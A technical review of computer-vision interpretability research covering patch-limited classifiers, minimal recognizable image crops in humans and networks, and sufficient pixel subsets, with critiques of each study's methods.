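Before BagNets, Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues (2017) examined in *PatchNet* what a model loses when it averages over small patches. PatchNet sorts pictures into two classes. A small convolutional network gives each patch a probability of belonging to class 1, and PatchNet averages these probabilities to get the result for the picture. An important difference is that a BagNet averages logits instead.

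In their example, class 0 consists of one entirely black picture, and class 1 of a black picture with a white upper left quarter. The model divides each into four patches. Let $p_0$ be the probability it gives a black patch and $p_1$ the probability it gives a white one. With equal numbers of both pictures, training minimizes

$$L = -\log(1 - p_0) - \log\left(\frac{3p_0 + p_1}{4}\right)$$

Raising $p_1$ always reduces the loss, so its best value is the maximum, 1. The best value for $p_0$ is then 1/3, a compromise because black patches occur in both classes. The average is 1/3 for the black picture and (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2 for the class 1 picture. If the average must be above 1/2 for a picture to be assigned to class 1, the model assigns both pictures to class 0 and is right half the time, even though it has identified the white patch perfectly.

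Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended this to pictures of class 1 with $a$ patches that also occur in class 0 and $b$ that don't, where $a > b$. Training then gives $p_0 = (a - b)/2a$. Every class 1 picture therefore still averages exactly 1/2, while the class 0 average rises towards 1/2 as the distinctive patches become rarer. If they make up 5% of a class 1 picture, the averages are 0.5 for class 1 and 0.474 for class 0. A lower threshold could still separate the classes here, but real pictures vary, and that variation could easily be larger than the gap.

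Averaging logits reduces the problem because a logit has no upper limit, so one rare patch can outweigh many uninformative ones. If each black patch has a logit of −1 and the white patch has a logit of 9, the class 1 picture averages 1.5, a probability of 82%.

The effect of patch size depended on the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained PatchNet to tell normal cell nuclei from fibrocystic ones in 128-pixel pictures. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with 11-pixel patches to 81.8% with 17-pixel patches and 83.2% with 31-pixel patches, but smaller patches gave sharper heat maps. VGG-11, which used the whole picture, reached 90.5%.

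On photographs of cracked and perforated surfaces, the model limited to 31-pixel patches reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for VGG-11. The training set had only 80 pictures per class, but the same texture filled much of each picture, so each one supplied many training examples. The validation set had 80 pictures, so the gap amounts to 12 of them.

In a third test, on skin lesions, PatchNet with 21-pixel patches reached 75.3% accuracy and VGG-11 reached 74.2%. These scores are less informative than they look, because 483 of the 600 test pictures showed benign lesions and a program that always answered "benign" would have scored 80.5%.

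### Labelling every patch with the class of its picture

PatchNet and BagNets learn from the average over a whole picture. In *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022) instead trained ordinary ResNets on one patch at a time. They gave every patch the label of its picture, even if the patch showed only background. They classified a new picture by averaging the logits of all its patches.

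Many of these labels don't describe what the patch shows. A square of blue sky may be labelled "airplane" in one picture and "bird" in another. The loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability equal to its share among similar patches, so the network should give both classes a moderate probability for the sky. It should strongly favour "airplane" for a patch with a propeller, and averaging across patches can combine this evidence with the weaker evidence from the sky.

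The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes. STL-10 has pictures 96 pixels wide in ten classes.

| Patch width in pixels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.7% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 84.2% | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 24 | 94.6% | 75.0% | – |
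| 32 | 93.5% (whole) | 66.8% (whole) | 79.2% |
| 48 | – | – | 83.0% |
| 64 | – | – | 81.7% |
| 96 | – | – | 70.3% (whole) |

Even 4-pixel patches gave results far above guessing. In all three datasets, the best patch size was smaller than the whole picture. However, Madala and colleagues left out several standard measures against overfitting, which made the whole-picture networks weaker than they could have been. Random patches also reduce overfitting, because they supply more varied training data, so their advantage doesn't show that the rest of the picture was harmful.

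On ImageNet, where the whole-picture network did better, accuracy rose with patch size. ResNet-50 reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% with 64-pixel patches, 72.4% with 96 pixels and 74.7% with 128 pixels, against 78.4% for whole pictures. Patch training was also slow, with the 96-pixel network taking 1,280 passes through the data to reach 72.4%, while the whole-picture network took 88 to reach 78.4%.

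Madala and colleagues propose that convolutional networks trained in the usual way also work by labelling patches. Their evidence is a set of heat maps. They gave 32-pixel patches to two ResNet-50s, one trained on 96-pixel patches and the other on whole pictures, and plotted each network's logits at each patch's position. The maps looked alike, even for some pictures that the networks got wrong.

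This is a comparison by eye of selected examples, and both networks received isolated patches. It shows that a network trained on whole pictures also responds sensibly to patches, but not how that network reaches its label when given the whole picture. In one example the heat maps were similar, but the patch-trained network predicted "desk" and the other "desktop computer". Madala and colleagues suggest that the networks combine patch evidence differently, but the heat maps don't show how they combine it.

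### The smallest patch that is enough

Averaging over patches doesn't show how small a single sufficient patch can be. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, replaced the average with a maximum. Their model enlarges every patch to 32 × 32 pixels and scores it with a convolutional network. The picture's score for each class is the highest score any patch gives that class, so a single patch determines the label.

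Fonaryov and Lindenbaum first tried CIFAR-10, but small patches from similar classes were hard to tell apart. A wheel looks much the same on a car and a truck, so the model tended to favour one class at the expense of the other. They therefore assembled a variant whose ten classes were more distinct, including tree, person and insect. They used 25,000 greyscale images for training and 5,000 for testing, and trained 16 separate models, one for each even patch width from 2 to 32 pixels.

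Every class reached 50% accuracy with 12-pixel patches, which cover 14% of the picture. Average accuracy declined smoothly as patches became smaller, but in 3,492 of the 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the right class fell by more than 0.5 between two adjacent patch sizes. The average curve is smooth because the size at which this drop happened varied, even within a class.

A sharp fall in confidence may come from a change of network rather than the loss of a decisive feature. Each patch size had its own trained network, so moving from 12 to 10 pixels changes the network as well as the patch. Even two networks trained on the same patch size would disagree about some pictures, and choosing the largest of 15 differences makes it more likely that such a disagreement is picked. Training several networks for each size could measure this effect, and using one network for all sizes could avoid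 it.

The steps in size are also larger than they sound, since going from 12 to 10 pixels wide removes 31% of the patch's area. The softmax can also turn a moderate change in evidence into a large change in confidence. With two classes, if the right class's score goes from 1.5 points above the other's to 1.5 points below, its probability falls from 82% to 18%.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum define a picture's minimal recognizable patch as the smallest patch that gives the right label. If several patches of that size work, they take the one with the highest score. For 3,418 pictures, this size was also the one just before the largest fall in confidence.

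They also looked for patches that are minimal only locally. The model recognizes such a patch with a confidence above 0.5, but doesn't reach that confidence on any of the nine patches inside it that are 2 pixels narrower. Pictures had an average of 51.5 such patches, or 20.6 after they excluded near-duplicates shifted by one pixel. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 from such a patch to the highest-scoring of the nine smaller ones.

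Most of the minimal patches were too small for people to recognize. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum attribute this to the model's easier task of choosing among only ten classes. A curved edge may be enough to tell a car from a frog, a fish and seven other classes, but not from everything else a person might think of. The smallest sufficient patch therefore depends on the possible answers as well as on the object.

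### Patch-limited models in medicine

More recent patch-limited models show how the necessary patch size depends on what a doctor would look for. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) divided chest X-rays 512 pixels wide into 64 square patches, each 64 pixels wide. They ran each patch separately through the same network, EfficientNetV2-S, and averaged the logits before converting to probabilities so that a single patch could still have a large influence.

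Over ten findings, the patch model averaged an AUROC of 0.907, and the same network given whole X-rays averaged 0.908. Over all 14 labels, the patch model averaged 0.902 and the whole-image model 0.911. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

These averages don't show the large difference for pneumonia, where the AUROC was 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches. For support devices, a label for medical equipment visible in the X-ray, the AUROC stayed between 0.966 and 0.971 at every size.

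Wienholt and colleagues report that the patch model fell clearly behind only on pneumonia. There was no clear gap for enlarged heart, even though an enlarged heart is much wider than a 64-pixel patch. One likely reason is that the heart's edges, which heat maps for this condition typically mark, fit in a patch. Another possible reason is that a larger heart fills more patches and so changes the average. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had warned that very small patches can leave a network with little information beyond a structure's area.

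Restricting the model to small patches reduced performance more on everyday photographs than on X-rays. On Pascal VOC, whose pictures often contain several objects, AUROC after 30 passes through the training data was 0.959 for the patch model and 0.974 for the whole-image network. Wienholt and colleagues call this gap slightly larger than the one for X-rays, but the patch model detected only 64.0% of the objects present, compared with 81.4% for the whole-image network.

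Their maps also exposed a shortcut. In an X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, the patches with the most evidence for that label lay along a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Such maps can reveal a misleading object but not a misleading property of the whole image, such as higher contrast from one hospital's scanner, because that property appears in every patch.

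Early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, suits small patches better because its signs are tiny, scattered lesions. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet with 33-pixel patches on retinal photographs 512 pixels wide. They added a penalty that pushes most patch scores towards zero, so that only a few patches affect the prediction. The BagNet's accuracy was 90.6%, against 91.4% for ResNet-50, but the gap in AUROC was wider, at 0.904 against 0.935. Each network was more accurate on five of ten datasets from other sources.

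Three eye doctors marked the lesions in 65 of the photographs. About 94% of the patches that the BagNet ranked highest contained a marked lesion, compared with 66% of those chosen by a standard heat-map method applied to ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues caution that the approach may give poor explanations in advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

A model may appear patch-limited without being so. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, built a vision transformer for medical images whose class score is a sum of contributions from its output tokens:

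$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_c \cdot e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the network's final description of token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight the network gives it, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ belong to class $c$. The formula resembles a BagNet's average, but self-attention has already mixed information from the whole image into every $e_i$. A large contribution from a token in the upper left corner may therefore be caused by a lesion in the lower right.

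Zhang and colleagues train a second model to estimate which input squares supplied the information in each output token. They describe the result as approximate. Part of the training pulls the estimate towards the token's own square, so it may understate what came from elsewhere. A simpler check is to change distant pixels and see whether a token's contribution changes. In a BagNet, changing pixels outside a patch cannot change that patch's logit.

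## The smallest crops people and models recognize

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum looked for the smallest patches that a model could label. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, had instead looked for the smallest crops that people recognize and then showed those crops to computer models. They called a crop a minimal recognizable configuration, or MIRC, if people could recognize it but not any slightly smaller or blurrier version.

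### A tree of crops

The experiment started from ten greyscale photographs of objects from different classes, such as a fly, a ship, a horse and a pair of glasses. Every crop had five descendants. Four came from cutting 20% off the width and height, each time keeping a different corner, and the fifth showed the same content at 20% lower resolution. Each cut leaves 64% of the area, so the steps are much coarser than the one- or two-pixel changes that reveal fragile regions in networks.

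If at least half of the viewers recognized the object in a crop, the researchers showed its descendants to other people. A crop that passed while all five of its descendants failed was a MIRC, and the failed descendants were its sub-MIRCs. According to Ullman and colleagues, the results did not depend much on the 50% criterion.

About 14,000 people viewed a total of 3,553 different crops online. The researchers enlarged each crop to 100 × 100 pixels by interpolation and set no time limit. Nobody saw more than one crop from the same photograph, because someone who has already seen the whole horse, for example, may recognize it in a blurry crop they otherwise couldn't identify.

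Casile and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in 12 people who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of epileptic seizures. After seeing the full objects, the participants quickly learned to recognize sub-MIRCs. Their brain activity in response to the same picture also differed depending on whether they recognized it. A MIRC is therefore minimal only for somebody who hasn't seen the original.

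The recognition gap is the largest difference between the recognition rate of a MIRC and that of any of its descendants. If 90% of viewers recognize the MIRC and 20% recognize its worst descendant, the gap is 0.7. Ullman and colleagues give an average of 0.57 on their project page, but the figure usually quoted from the study is 0.71 ± 0.05. The two figures probably differ because of how the pairs were selected. According to a personal communication reported in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), the averages in the 2016 paper cover only MIRCs recognized by more than 65% of viewers and sub-MIRCs recognized by fewer than 20%, so every included pair has a gap of more than 0.45.

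Even 0.57 is a large fall for one step, and it means that many people fail at the same step. If each viewer had a different limit, the share who succeed would decline gradually as crops shrank. Ullman and colleagues infer from the sudden fall that different people use similar visual representations.

Chance probably adds a little to the gap, because the search selects parents that scored above the threshold and descendants that scored below it, which favours pairs in which luck widened the difference. If every participant saw ten crops, each crop had about 39 viewers on average, and a true recognition rate of 50% would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. An error of this size can't account for most of a gap of 0.57.

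### The same crops shown to models

The researchers then tested five kinds of model on the MIRCs and sub-MIRCs: HMAX, which imitates the visual pathway primates use to recognize objects; three computer vision methods from before deep learning became standard; and a deep convolutional network. The average gap for models was 0.14 ± 0.24, and the models were also worse than people at recognizing the MIRCs themselves.

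Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and learning processes that are "critical for recognition" and that the models lacked. Based on early modelling, they hypothesized that people first form a rough idea of which class a crop might show and then check the crop for details specific to that class. A network that processes an image in one forward pass has no such second stage.

### Parts and relations inside a minimal crop

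People need nearly everything in a MIRC to recognize the object, so comparing it with a sub-MIRC can show which details matter to them. In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) first asked online workers to label the parts they saw in minimal crops. The workers consistently identified an average of eight elements per crop, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. Some elements were tiny, such as a horse's eye, which could take up only one or two pixels.

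The researchers then compared each sub-MIRC with its MIRC to find what it had lost. Sometimes it was a part, such as a piece of contour, and sometimes a relation between parts, such as two contours meeting at a sharp bend. They checked whether the same loss occurred in other pairs and whether adding the relation to a computer model helped it find the parts.

This model receives a crop and a proposed class, such as "horse's head", and locates the expected parts. Its basic version used only the positions of the parts and their local appearance. The extended version added relations such as whether two contours are parallel, whether one continues smoothly into another, and whether a point lies inside a region. Ben-Yosef and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's parts and those people had marked, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The basic version scored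 0.48, the extended version scored 0.62, and human annotators scored 0.78 against one another, so the added relations closed almost half of the gap between the basic version and human agreement.

This improvement shows that the relations help a model that already knows the class, but not that people use them to recognize the object. To test this, Ben-Yosef and colleagues removed single relations from minimal crops and tested people again. In one crop, they recoloured at most four pixels to match their neighbours, so that the horse's eye was no longer a dark spot. In sketches made from a bicycle crop, they altered the straightness of the frame's tubes. Recognition fell significantly for many of the relations they tested, which is fairly direct evidence that people depend on them. A minimal crop can therefore contain a detailed arrangement of parts despite its small size.

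### Letting a network choose its own crops

All the crops in the 2016 comparison were at the limit of what people could recognize. Funke and colleagues tested a network at its own limit. They used BagNet-33 because it can process images as small as 33 pixels across without changes.

The search started from the usual 224-pixel version of a photograph. If BagNet-33 gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5, the program scored the four corner crops at 80% of the size, along with a version at lower resolution. It kept the version with the highest probability and repeated the process until every new version fell below 0.5. The last version to reach 0.5 was the network's MIRC. The program enlarged any crop smaller than 33 pixels back to that size.

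The average gap was 0.99 ± 0.01 on the photographs from the 2016 study and was also large on ImageNet photographs. For the glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. When the researchers tried every possible crop position instead of only the four corners, they found smaller MIRCs but similar gaps.

The figure of 0.99 comes from very few pictures. Funke and colleagues left out the photograph of an eye because ImageNet has no suitable class, and BagNet-33 reached a probability of 0.5 on only three of the other nine. The ImageNet test is more substantial, since about 60% of its 1,000 photographs had a MIRC. The researchers also had to judge which ImageNet classes matched the original objects. For "car", they added the probabilities of ten classes, from ambulance to sports car.

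Funke and colleagues argue that human bias shaped the earlier study. Its designers took people as the reference, chose crops at the limit of human recognition, and interpreted the models' different behaviour as a sign that the models lacked something. In the experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, small changes to a crop that sharply altered a network's answer made much less difference to people. By the same reasoning, this would mean that people lack features critical for recognition, which nobody would conclude. Funke and colleagues think that both people and networks can recognize small crops and suddenly fail when the crops shrink further, but that they need different details.

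### Testing the two conclusions

The choice of crops alone could produce much of the contrast reported in 2016. Suppose two observers recognize an object almost every time in crops of a certain size or larger, and almost never in smaller ones. The first observer's limit is 40 pixels and the second's is 30. The first observer's MIRC is then 40 pixels wide and its sub-MIRC 32. The second observer recognizes both crops and so has a gap of about zero, even though the two limits are equally sharp. An average gap of 0.14 on crops chosen by people therefore doesn't show that the models lacked sharp limits of their own.

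The same problem affects the finding that models recognized fewer of the MIRCs. By definition, at least half of the viewers had recognized each MIRC, so the selection favored people over the models. The result still shows that people could use details that these models could not. Testing whether people need less of an object overall would require comparing the size of their MIRCs with the size of MIRCs selected using the models' responses.

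BagNet-33's gap of 0.99 and the human gap of 0.71 measure different things, so they don't show that the network has a sharper limit than people. The human gap is a difference between shares of viewers, while the network's is a difference between two softmax probabilities from one network. One person who recognizes the MIRC but not the sub-MIRC has a gap of 1, but the average over many people is lower if some of them fail one step earlier or later.

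Softmax probabilities also depend on the scale of the logits. In a network with only two classes, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.0002 means that the correct class's logit goes from 9.2 above the other class's to 8.5 below it. Dividing all logits by 5 would leave every label unchanged, but the probabilities would become 0.86 and 0.15, shrinking the gap from almost 1 to 0.71. The match with the human figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that the difference between 0.99 and 0.71 means little. Funke and colleagues note that deep networks tend to be overconfident.

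The studies also define the gap differently. Ullman and colleagues subtract the worst descendant's score from the MIRC's, whereas Funke and colleagues subtract the best descendant's score. If a MIRC scores 0.8 and its descendants score 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first definition gives 0.7 and the second 0.35. This difference can't explain BagNet's high figure, because the first definition would have made it at least as high.

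A search that stops at a threshold always finds some gap, because the MIRC must score at least 0.5 and its descendants must score less. This rule alone does not produce a gap of 0.99, since a score that fell by 0.05 at each step would give a gap of only about 0.05. However, some networks rarely give intermediate probabilities. If a network gives every crop a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, the gap will be 0.98 whether the last step removed a decisive feature or only shifted the image enough to change an unstable answer. Averaging scores over nearby positions would help to separate these two causes.

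Funke and colleagues therefore have good reason to reject the claim that machines in general are insensitive to small losses of detail. Their experiment is weaker evidence that people and networks fail in a similar way. BagNet-33 ignores how distant parts are arranged, so its score may drop suddenly for a different reason than people's scores do.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer experiment would use the same photographs and the same tree of crops to find one set of MIRCs for people and another for networks, then test both groups on both sets. If each group had a large gap only on its own crops, the two would have similarly sharp limits but use different details. If networks had small gaps even on their own crops, that would support Ullman and colleagues' original conclusion.

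The final scores should come from new viewers and from networks that took no part in choosing the crops, which would remove gaps caused by luck in the selection. Testing many separately trained networks would give the share that label a crop correctly, as in the human experiment. Both groups would also need the same list of possible answers and the same definition of the gap. The results should include photographs that an observer failed to recognize even when whole, because leaving them out hides how much more often one group fails on them.

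Some differences would remain. People could look at a crop for as long as they liked, while BagNet-33 processes a still image once. Ullman and colleagues list two later studies that suggest viewing time matters. The title of a 2020 paper by Benoni, Harari and Ullman states that recognition of minimal images develops for "up to seconds of presentation time". The title of a 2021 paper by Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar states that the interplay of eye movements and the retina can explain how people perceive MIRCs. Limiting people to a brief glimpse would make the conditions more similar, but it could remove the process that Ullman and colleagues think distinguishes people from models.

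### Replications with newer models

Few researchers have repeated these experiments with newer models, and none appear to have published a replication on still images with vision transformers or vision-language models. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* extends the search for machine-chosen MIRCs to convolutional networks with different receptive fields, using pictures from a sketch dataset. Widening the receptive field beyond 47 pixels improved accuracy only slightly. The study concludes that the networks mostly need local features covering no more than 4–5% of the image.

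The closest recent tests use video. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021), researchers trimmed clips in space and time until fewer than half of the viewers recognized the action, then tested convolutional video networks. In a typical minimal clip, 75% of people named the action correctly, but the correct action was not among the ten highest-scoring answers of the network C3D.

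A larger project compared people with Side4Video, a small trainable network attached to a CLIP vision transformer. *Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of cropped kitchen videos filmed from the point of view of the person performing the action. Their follow-up, *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), expanded the comparison using answers from 4,360 participants about versions of 36 videos.

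People chose the minimal crops, as in 2016. Their recognition rate fell by 31 to 43 percentage points from MIRC to sub-MIRC, depending on the action. The change in the model's performance ranged from a gain of 2.3 points for "close" to a loss of 19.4 points for "turn on". Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues describe the model's performance as generally stable or improving, but in their own figures it improved for only two of the 14 actions.

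This comparison has the same weaknesses as the original. The human figures are shares of viewers while the model's are changes in confidence, and no one used the model to choose the crops. Some of the model's gaps may also be small because its confidence was already low. Half of the videos were included in the dataset because another model did not rank the right action among its top five answers. For "serve", Side4Video's average change was 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is hard to explain unless its confidence was already close to zero.

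Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues marked the hands and objects taking part in each action and measured how much of them stayed visible in each crop. Crops that made people fail had removed an average of 24% of the active object's original visible area. For the model, the average was 14.4% when its answer became wrong and 13.7% when it stayed right, so losing the object did little to explain its errors.

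In one video of someone putting something down in a kitchen, a crop kept most of the hand and object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects. People still recognized the action, but the model's classification changed from "put" to "close". Another crop of the same video kept only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand, along with 79% of the surroundings, and the model still classified it as "put". This suggests the model relied more on the kitchen than on the action in that video. The averages across videos show a similar but weaker pattern. Crops that made a correct classification wrong removed 9.7% of the surrounding objects on average, compared with 5.9% for crops that corrected a wrong one.

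## Sufficient pixel sets of any shape

The crops discussed so far were rectangles, which can include many unneeded pixels when the evidence lies in separate places. Suppose a network recognizes a bicycle from two 20-by-20-pixel pieces of its wheels, and the outer edges of the two pieces are 120 pixels apart. Together the pieces contain 800 pixels, but the smallest square that holds both contains 14,400. A search that can keep any set of pixels can leave out everything between the pieces.

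Allowing sets of any shape makes the search much harder. A 224-pixel picture contains about 3.8 million squares, few enough to test one by one, but $2^{50{,}176}$ sets of pixels. Practical searches therefore take shortcuts, and they find small sets without proving that no smaller one exists. The results are also harder to interpret, because a square of fur shows a texture that a person can name, whereas fifty scattered pixels show neither texture nor outline. With so many possible sets, some may produce the right label only because of a quirk of one network.

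### Removing pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed explaining a model's decision by a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of inputs that is enough for the same decision when all others are missing. For pictures, let $f_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class $c$, let $x_S$ again be the picture with only $S$ visible, and let $\tau$ be a chosen threshold. Then $S$ is a sufficient input subset if

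$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad f_c(x_{S'}) < \tau \ \text{ for every smaller set } S' \subset S.$$

This definition requires a certain confidence as well as the right label, unlike the earlier definition of sufficiency. Both depend on the baseline value. Kelly and Chockler also consider pixel sets that keep the label no matter what fills the rest of the image. They prove that these sets are the same as abductive explanations, a standard notion in logic-based work on classifiers.

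The usual way to find a sufficient input subset is backward selection. Starting from the whole picture, the program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, finds the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and keeps that one masked. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

A picture of three pixels, a, b and c, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, shows how this works and how it can miss a smaller set. Masking a leaves a confidence of 0.97, masking b leaves 0.95 and masking c leaves 0.93, so the program removes a first. Of the other two, b alone scores 0.7 and c alone scores 0.6, so the program removes c next and b last. It then puts the pixels back in reverse order. Pixel b alone is below the threshold, but b and c together reach 0.97, so the program returns that pair. Pixel a alone might have scored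 0.92, which would meet the threshold, but the program never tested it alone.

For a picture with $p$ pixels, backward selection needs about $p^2/2$ runs of the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) needed 30 to 60 seconds for each 32 × 32 picture from CIFAR-10. A 299 × 299 ImageNet picture would have taken about 4 billion runs. For ImageNet they therefore used the network's gradient to estimate the effects of masking each pixel separately, without a new run for each one, and removed 100 pixels per step. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

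### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the pixel-by-pixel search to ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 0.99, the average subset contained 22 to 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels, depending on the network.

They then kept the 5% of pixels that the search removed last, about 51 per picture, and set the others to zero. ResNet18 labelled 94.8% of these pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% of whole pictures, and the other two networks also lost less than half a percentage point. All three did no better than guessing on a random 5% of pixels.

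The search accounts for part of this result. It keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's predicted class, whether or not that class is correct, so accuracy stays the same if the predictions do. But the search doesn't guarantee that 51 pixels will be enough. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the subsets than about the whole pictures.

Four people tried to classify 100 of these pictures, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on whole pictures. As with the minimal crops of the previous section, the comparison is biased by the selection, here in favour of the networks because it was based on their responses. It still shows that people could recognize little in the networks'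 5% of pixels.

The subsets also failed on other networks. Carter and colleagues tested other networks on the subsets that one ResNet18 had labelled with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its training run, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 reached 27.5%, although all of these designs label more than 90% of whole pictures correctly. A sufficient subset can therefore be specific to one trained network and may be weak evidence about the design.

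The subsets were larger for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, than for single networks. Carter and colleagues suggest this is because the pixels must be sufficient for several of the networks at once.

### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions without features meaningful to people. They report this problem in Inception v3, an ImageNet network from about 2015. At a threshold of 0.9, the sufficient pixel subsets covered 9.1% of the picture on average, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". The subset for a pizza lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and the subset for a traffic light was sky.

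Many pixels in the ImageNet subsets lay along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. Their checks on CIFAR-10 make this interpretation uncertain. ResNet20's subsets clustered at the bottom edge, but the cluster moved towards the centre when the program broke ties between pixels at random. The gradient search used for ImageNet also produced subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10, where the pixel-by-pixel search had given a different pattern. Every subset was sufficient, but its location depended partly on the search method.

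Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets contain real information about the class or only exploit overconfident networks. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 training picture, then tested them on the selected 5% of each test picture.

| Pixels chosen by | That network's own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
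| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| Chance | – | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixel subsets carry valid statistical signals found throughout the dataset. On this view, overinterpretation is a fault of the benchmark as well as the networks, because a network can score highly on the test by using patterns that people find meaningless.

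Another, less striking explanation for the table is that ResNet18's choice of pixels may reveal the class it predicted. ResNet18 chose the pixels using the whole test picture, and a new network could learn to recover its prediction from their pattern. This would explain why accuracy depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them. It would also explain why a new ResNet20 reached 94.88% on ResNet18's pixels, although the same design reaches only 92.52% on whole pictures. It's hard to see how removing 95% of a picture could by itself add information about its class.

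The bottom row avoids this problem because randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal a prediction. Its accuracy of just over 50% shows that even scattered pixels contain a real signal, though a much weaker one than the other rows suggest. On ImageNet, the difference between selected and random pixels was smaller. Inception v3 reached 71.4% when trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels and 64.5% on a random 10%, compared with 77.2% on whole pictures. A random 10% of a 299×299 picture is about 8,900 pixels spread evenly across it, which gives a coarse view of the whole scene.

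Retraining also can't show which pixels the original networks used. When Carter and colleagues gave whole pictures to the ResNet18s trained on selected pixels, accuracy was only 21%. They point out that whole pictures look nothing like these networks' training images, and that the networks may have learned different features.

### How ReX builds a pixel set

Backward selection starts with a whole picture and removes pixels. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a program that ranks the pixels and then adds them to an empty picture.

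ReX ranks pixels by first dividing the picture at random into four rectangular parts and testing combinations of visible and hidden parts. Each part gets a score called responsibility. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example that a part scores 1 if it brings back the original label alone, and that if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5. ReX then splits the parts with high responsibility into smaller ones and repeats the test. It runs this process 20 times from different random divisions and averages the scores into a map. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the network's top class is the same as for the whole picture.

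The number of network runs ReX needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, according to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), while in backward selection it grows with the square. ReX needs fewer runs because it assumes that important pixels lie in important parts of the image. Chockler and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when such pixels are surrounded by others with very low responsibility. ReX is therefore likely to miss the scattered patterns that backward selection finds. This may be why its sets almost always lie inside or overlap the human-drawn outline of the object, while many of the pixels Carter and colleagues found in ImageNet images lay near the image borders.

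Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 networks from five families, using weights available in February 2024. The table covers six of the networks and the half of the pictures that had public labels. It gives the average share of the picture that was sufficient for each network.

| Network | All pictures | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
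| EVA Giant (vision transformer) | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT Large (vision transformer) | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Inception V4 | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets of the ConvNeXt and EVA networks may be a sign of overfitting. They also offer a more favourable explanation, that these networks cope well with the flat background ReX puts around the visible pixels. The sizes alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a network that tolerates a flat background will have small sets even if it uses most of an ordinary photograph.

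The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$ with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets without a common pixel:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

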